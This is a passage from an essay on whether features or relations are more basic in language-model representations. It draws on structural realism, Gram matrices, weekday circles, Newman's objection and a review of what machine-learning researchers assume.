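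Chakravartty (2012), in *Ontological Priority*, observes that supporters of ontic structural realism agree in emphasising relations at the expense of things, but that this agreement hides a lack of clarity about the key terms. "More basic" is one source of confusion, since it can mean at least three things:

- In explanation, relations are more basic if they explain why the features are as they are.
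- In identity, relations are more basic if they make each feature the particular feature it is.
- In existence, relations are more basic if they could exist without features, but not the reverse.

Things can exist before a relation and still depend on it for their roles. A marriage, for example, can't exist without two people, who were there before it, but they are spouses only because of the marriage.

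### Explaining the arrangement

Researchers build the toy models of superposition from a list of features, so these models can't show that features come first in language models too. The researchers also have to specify which features tend to be active together, and even making the features independent specifies a relation between them. These relations affect how the model arranges the features. When Elhage and colleagues changed only the correlations, the shapes changed.

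The theory of word co-occurrence derives word vectors from the probabilities of word pairs. It doesn't need the frequencies of single words as a separate input, because Karkada and colleagues define a word's frequency as the sum of its row in the table of pair probabilities. But the frequencies don't determine the pair probabilities. Suppose a language has two words, each making up half of the text. If they mix at random, all four ordered pairs have a probability of 0.25. If they never appear near each other, the two same-word pairs each have a probability of 0.5, and the mixed pairs have a probability of 0. Each row adds up to 0.5 in both cases. So in this theory, the facts about pairs include the facts about single words, plus information that single words don't provide.

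This is the best case for the relations-first view as a claim about explanation, but the relations that explain the vectors are in the text. The calculation that produces the vectors also produces the angles between them, so the angles don't explain the vectors. The words must also be there from the start, since the table needs a row for each.

In the latent-variable model, both the vectors and the co-occurrences follow from the time of year. Each word has a date when it is most common, and the gap between two words' dates determines how often they appear together. A fact about each word thus explains a relation between words, so features come first. But only the gaps between dates matter, so the embedding would be the same if every word peaked three months later. Karkada and colleagues note that shifting all the positions by the same amount leaves the co-occurrence table unchanged.

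A derivation is weak evidence about which of two things explains the other, because it can often run in both directions. One can calculate angles from vectors and rebuild the vectors from their inner products. Interventions are more informative. Erasing the co-occurrences between months barely changed the circle formed by their vectors, so January's position depends on its relations to thousands of seasonal words rather than to the other months. For word embeddings, this supports explaining a word's vector by its relations to the whole vocabulary rather than to its neighbours on the circle.

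Co-occurrence doesn't explain every feature, so whether relations come first in explanation depends on the feature. In Prieto and colleagues' network for addition, the circles came from the calculation instead. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, attention heads work out the character count from the lengths of tokens.

### What a table of inner products determines

A theorem supports the relations-first view of identity. The Gram matrix, the table of all inner products between vectors in a set, determines the vectors except for a rotation or reflection of the whole set.

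We can check this by hand for the directions for cat, happy and French. We start with only the table, in which all three vectors have length 1 and the inner products are 0.6 for cat and happy, 0 for cat and French, and −0.8 for happy and French. We can put cat anywhere on the unit circle, so we put it at (1, 0). Happy must then have a first entry of 0.6, and since it has length 1, it is either (0.6, 0.8) or (0.6, −0.8). We choose (0.6, 0.8). French must have a first entry of 0, so it is (0, 1) or (0, −1), and only (0, −1) has an inner product of −0.8 with happy. Our only free choices were where to put cat and on which side of it to put happy, which amount to a rotation and a reflection.

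The general proof is short. Let the columns of *A* and *B* be two sets of vectors with the same Gram matrix, so that *AᵀA* = *BᵀB*. For any list of weights *c*,

‖*Ac*‖² = *cᵀAᵀAc* = *cᵀBᵀBc* = ‖*Bc*‖²

Every weighted sum of the first set therefore has the same length as the matching sum of the second set. If two sums of the first set are equal, their difference has length zero. The matching difference in the second set then also has length zero, so sending *Ac* to *Bc* is a consistent rule. It is a linear map that preserves all lengths, so it is a rotation, a reflection or both. Karkada and colleagues rely on a related fact when they describe the months by their PCA coordinates alone, because those coordinates reproduce all the inner products of the centred vectors.

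In a layer with no special axes, the missing rotation doesn't matter, because rotating every vector in the layer and the weights that read them leaves all readings the same. Esfeld and Lam base their main argument about space and time on a similar freedom in general relativity. If one starts with a solution of Einstein's equations, smoothly moves the points inside an empty region, and carries the gravitational field along with them, the result is another solution. If each point had its own identity, these would be two different universes that agree everywhere outside the region, and the theory could not predict which one we live in. The two solutions describe the same universe if the points have no identity apart from their relations.

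The parallel with networks is close but incomplete. Two networks that differ by a rotation give the same outputs, but their files still contain different numbers, whereas no comparable fact would tell the two universes apart.

A network can also compute the same thing after a change that alters the Gram matrix, if its weights change to match. Suppose we double the second entry of every activation and halve the weights that read it. Happy becomes (0.6, 1.6) and French becomes (0, −2), so their inner product goes from −0.8 to −3.2. A neuron that used to read happy with the vector (0, 1.25) now uses (0, 0.625) and still gets 1. In general, if *T* is any invertible matrix, we can replace each feature vector *w* by *Tw* and each reading vector *r* by (*T*⁻¹)ᵀ*r*, and every *r* · *w* stays the same. All these changes preserve the relations between a feature and the weights that read it, but some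 of them alter the relations between two features.

Many language models restrict this freedom, because they divide each activation by roughly its own length before passing it to a layer. Unlike a rotation, a stretch usually changes that length, so the angles between features mean more in such a model than in one without this step. But the angles still depend on how they are measured. In their work on categories, Park and colleagues had to choose a way of measuring angles before they could show that any concepts were at right angles.

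### Which day is Monday?

Even a fixed table of inner products may not determine which feature is which. This follows from the geometry of weekday circles, though the papers on them do not discuss it.

If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle, each day has the same set of inner products with the other six. The table of these inner products stays the same if we move every name forward by one day or reverse the order of the names. It has 14 symmetries in all, seven rotations and seven reflections, so the inner products alone don't distinguish Monday from Thursday.

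There are 5,040 ways to assign seven names to seven vectors. The table narrows these down by an amount that depends on the shape:

| Arrangement of seven vectors | Symmetries | What the inner products leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Regular simplex | 5,040 | Everything |
| Evenly spaced circle | 14 | The starting day and the direction |
| Symmetrical arch with two ends | 2 | The direction |
| Unevenly spaced circle | Usually 1 | Nothing |

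The more symmetrical an arrangement is, the less its internal relations can identify its members. This is awkward for the relations-first view, because the relational explanation depends on symmetry. Karkada and colleagues assume that no position on a scale such as the calendar is special. The better that assumption holds, the better they can predict the circle of months, but the harder it is to tell from the circle which month is January.

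Philosophers of physics have met the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Simon Saunders's answer for pairs of electrons that share all their properties. In one such pair, the spins are opposite in every direction, although neither electron has a definite spin of its own. An electron can't have a spin opposite to its own, so the relation shows that there must be two electrons. Saunders calls such things weakly discernible. Critics object that the relation presupposes two things, so it can't be what makes them two.

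Weekdays spaced evenly around a circle are also weakly discernible. Monday's vector has an inner product of 0.62 with Tuesday's but 1 with itself, so the two must be different vectors. These relations establish how many vectors there are, but not which one represents Monday. Physicists can do without a fact about which electron is which, and Esfeld and Lam say of some points in space-time only that there are several. For weekdays, there is such a fact to explain, because one particular vector responds to the word "Monday".

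One reply is that real circles are uneven. Gupta and colleagues measured gaps of about 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days, compared with about 51 in an even circle. An uneven circle usually has no symmetries, so each day has its own pattern of inner products, and Monday can be identified from the table.

Identifying Monday by the uneven gaps between the days relies on an accident, however. Suppose that further training evened out the gaps and changed nothing else. If the gaps made Monday what it is, the days would lose their identities, even though the model would still answer questions about Monday correctly. Engels and colleagues' interventions come close to testing this. They changed the model's answers using points from a circle with equal gaps, although converting the points back into activations may have stretched the circle. The model could evidently identify the day without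 the natural gaps.

A better reply is to include relations to things outside the circle. In Mistral, words about the weekend fall between Saturday and Sunday. If we add one vector for "weekend" exactly halfway between them, only two of the 14 symmetries remain: leaving everything in place, and a reflection that swaps Saturday with Sunday, Friday with Monday and Thursday with Tuesday. The reflection leaves Wednesday in place, so Wednesday is the only day we can identify. Adding any word closer to Sunday than to Saturday removes the reflection, and then we can identify every day.

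The relations to inputs, outputs and weights are more direct. One vector appears when the text contains "Monday", and later layers use it to make "Tuesday" the answer to a question about the next day. These relations would identify the Monday vector whether the seven vectors formed a perfectly even circle or were at right angles and formed no circle.

Esfeld and Lam compare their view with the theory that a belief gets its content from its place in a web of other beliefs. They concede that some relations in the web must matter more than others, since otherwise any change would alter the content of every belief. The same applies to features. If the identity of the Monday feature depended equally on its angle with every other feature, learning one new word would turn it into a different feature. The relations to texts and reading weights are the natural ones to favour, because they determine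 what the model does with the feature.

This reply defends identifying a feature by its relations, but not by its relations to other features. Garg and colleagues define a feature as a function from texts to numbers, which already identifies Monday by its relation to texts without mentioning any other feature. Someone who thinks features are more basic than the relations among them can therefore accept the whole reply. The clearest exceptions are the matching tags that Wattenberg and Viégas discuss, which carry information only by resembling one another.

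### Comparing representations by their similarities

Psychologists were comparing representations by their relations long before language models existed. In 1970 Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman asked people to judge how similar 15 US states are in shape, once from the names alone and once from drawn outlines. The two sets of judgments agreed closely. Shepard and Chipman argued that states with similar shapes must have similar mental representations, but that the representation of Colorado doesn't have to be rectangular. They called this correspondence between similarities in shape and similarities in representation a second-order isomorphism.

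In 2008 Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and co-workers turned the idea into a standard method in neuroscience, representational similarity analysis. A researcher shows the same pictures to a person and a computer model, records in a table for each how different the responses to each pair of pictures are, and compares the two tables. This works even though a brain scan and a network layer share no axes, for much the same reason that a Gram matrix doesn't depend on rotation.

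The method requires the researcher to know which row of each table belongs to which picture, so it doesn't rely on relations alone, though it may seem to. Without those labels, the researcher would have to search for the best match between the rows, and two circles of evenly spaced weekdays would match equally well in 14 ways. The method's success therefore shows that relations are a good basis for comparing two systems, but not that they are enough to identify what each system represents.

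### Could there be relations without features?

The most common objection to the ontic view is that relations need relata, the things that stand in them. For example, there is no case of "larger than" unless something is larger than something else. The ordinary mathematical definition of a structure also presupposes relata, because it starts with a set of objects (Frigg and Votsis 2011).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two ways of making sense of relations without relata. The first is to treat a relation as a universal, which we can study apart from its instances, as we do when we reason about "larger than" in general. Esfeld and Lam answer that this works for abstract mathematics, but a relation in the physical world has to hold between one thing and another. The second is to say that the relata are themselves made of relations, and so on without end. In a computer this process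 stops somewhere, because an activation is a list of stored numbers. Feature splitting therefore only resembles an endless regress, even though a larger dictionary can always divide "French" into more specific features.

The moderate position has the best reply to this objection, since it keeps the relata and denies only that they have natures of their own. But even that denial is hard to maintain for inner products, because once two vectors are given as lists of numbers, their inner product follows by arithmetic. Entangled electrons, by contrast, interest philosophers because their relation does not follow from anything about each electron separately. The survey *Ontic Structural Realism* describes the view's claim to suit modern physics as its main attraction. Feature geometry does not offer the view that kind of support.

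The numbers can fairly be called relations too when describing what the model computes, since they give a vector's position relative to axes that could have been different. But there are still things being related, because each rotated version of the network contains vectors.

However, the things related need not be features. Activations exist whether or not they consist of features, and they can be near or far from one another, and more or less similar. In Mendel's imaginary space, where distance is difference in meaning, the things related are sentences, and "blue" and "boat" are only clusters that an SAE finds afterwards. So the objection shows that there must be vectors of some kind, but not that there must be separate features.

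### Newman's objection

In 1928 the mathematician M. H. A. Newman raised a different problem, against Bertrand Russell's claim that science tells us only about the structure of the world. Suppose all we know about seven things is that some relation orders them in a single loop, like the days of the week. We can number any seven coins at random and let *R* hold between each coin and the next, and between the last and the first. *R* then has the same structure. In standard mathematics a relation is just a set of pairs, so *R* exists even if it means nothing. What we know about the seven things is therefore true of any seven things. William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman revived the argument in 1985 and concluded that, if we know only structure, the only thing left to discover about the unobservable world is how many objects it contains.

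The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several replies to Newman's objection. Ladyman rejects the idea that a relation is just a set of pairs. Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi add further conditions, such as that a relation must hold by physical necessity. Yudell argues in *Melia and Saatsi on structural realism* (2010) that this amounts to limiting which relations count, a solution Melia and Saatsi had rejected. Votsis denies in *Is Structure Not Enough?* that Newman has shown structural claims to be uninformative. Esfeld and Lam give the simplest answer, that their claims are about specific physical relations, not just the existence of some relation or other.

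That answer works well for features. The claim that cosine similarity puts the weekday vectors in calendar order is informative because cosine similarity could have put them in any other order, whereas there is always some relation that puts them in calendar order.

Newman's objection also has a practical counterpart in interpretability, although neither Newman nor his critics discuss it. If the vectors for the seven days of the week are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others, a linear map can send them to any seven points in a plane. A readout fitted to those vectors can put the days on a circle in calendar order, in alphabetical order or in the shape of a letter. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the existence of a linear map that arranges the days in a circle therefore shows little more than that the seven vectors are independent.

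The remedy is again to restrict the relation before looking at the labels. The weekday plane that Engels and colleagues found by clustering dictionary features is therefore better evidence than the map they fitted to an ideal circle. Shai and colleagues instead dealt with the problem by testing their triangle of beliefs on held-out data and shuffled labels.

### Existence and prediction

No finding about geometry seems able to show that relations exist without features, or that features exist without relations. One can state any result about circles or clusters in terms of vectors or their inner products. Both versions lead to the same predictions about plots and interventions, as long as the inner products include those with the reading weights.

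Structural realists have a more useful test for sciences other than fundamental physics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ladyman and Don Ross adapted Daniel Dennett's idea of a "real pattern". Roughly, a pattern is real if it makes a description simpler and supports predictions that we couldn't make as well without it. A wave on a beach is real to a surfer in this sense, although it has fuzzy edges and is made only of water. What counts as real can depend on the scale we look at, and a pattern may be an object, a relation or something else.

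By this test, the seven weekday features are real patterns, because they predict that the model's response will stay nearly constant around each day and change quickly in between. The calendar order is also a real pattern, because it predicts which wrong days get the most probability. For character counts, once we know the position on the curve, the ten dictionary features in Claude 3.5 Haiku add little to the prediction, although they helped Gurnee and colleagues find the curve. Both features and relations can pass the test, which does not rank them, and the answer can differ from case to case.

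Ladyman and Ross do not themselves apply this idea to feature geometry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions one attempt to extend structural realism to the cognitive sciences, by Majid Beni in 2019, which draws on connectionist networks and patterns of activation.

### What machine-learning researchers assume

In *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, Culcu (2025) asked whether machine-learning researchers take sides in this debate without saying so. The review covered papers from 2005 to 2025 that dealt with learned representations and had roughly 20 citations per year since publication. Searches in four databases yielded 27 papers, which Culcu cut to ten and then to five.

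Culcu classified the five papers with up to three questions. The first is whether the paper treats the parts of a network as things in their own right or only as nodes in a structure. The second is whether it describes the structure as something researchers discover or something they impose. If they discover it, the third is whether it is an empirical pattern or an abstract mathematical object. None of the papers came out as structural realism. Three came out as "structural idealism", in which structures are human constructions that help with organisation and prediction. One was eliminative, meaning that only structures exist, and one was non-eliminative, meaning that entities exist but their position in a structure defines them.

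This is weak evidence about the field. Culcu chose the five papers partly because they could be understood without specialist knowledge, and nobody else checked the classifications. Even in a random sample of five, finding none would be compatible with a true share of up to 45%, at 95% confidence. The papers cover interpretability in general, the philosophy of machine learning, reasoning with ontologies, and explainable reinforcement learning, and none is about the geometry of features.

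The paper explains only one of its classifications, that of Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. Culcu takes one of the quoted passages, about why people want models to be interpretable, to show that Lipton sees the structure of representations as a construction too. But someone could hold that people want explanations for practical reasons and also believe that networks pick up real patterns in their data.

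The result also depends on definitions. Culcu reserves "structural realism" for the view that structures exist in nature and scientists discover them. He puts the view that there are no individual objects, only relational structure, in a separate category, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts it as a form of ontic structural realism. Whether structures are discovered or constructed is also a different question from whether features or relations are more basic, since one can discover either.

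Recent work on feature geometry would probably score differently on Culcu's criteria. Karkada and colleagues conclude that the curves and circles in language models "originate in the statistical symmetries of natural language". By those criteria, researchers discover this structure, and it is empirical because it depends on a particular body of text.
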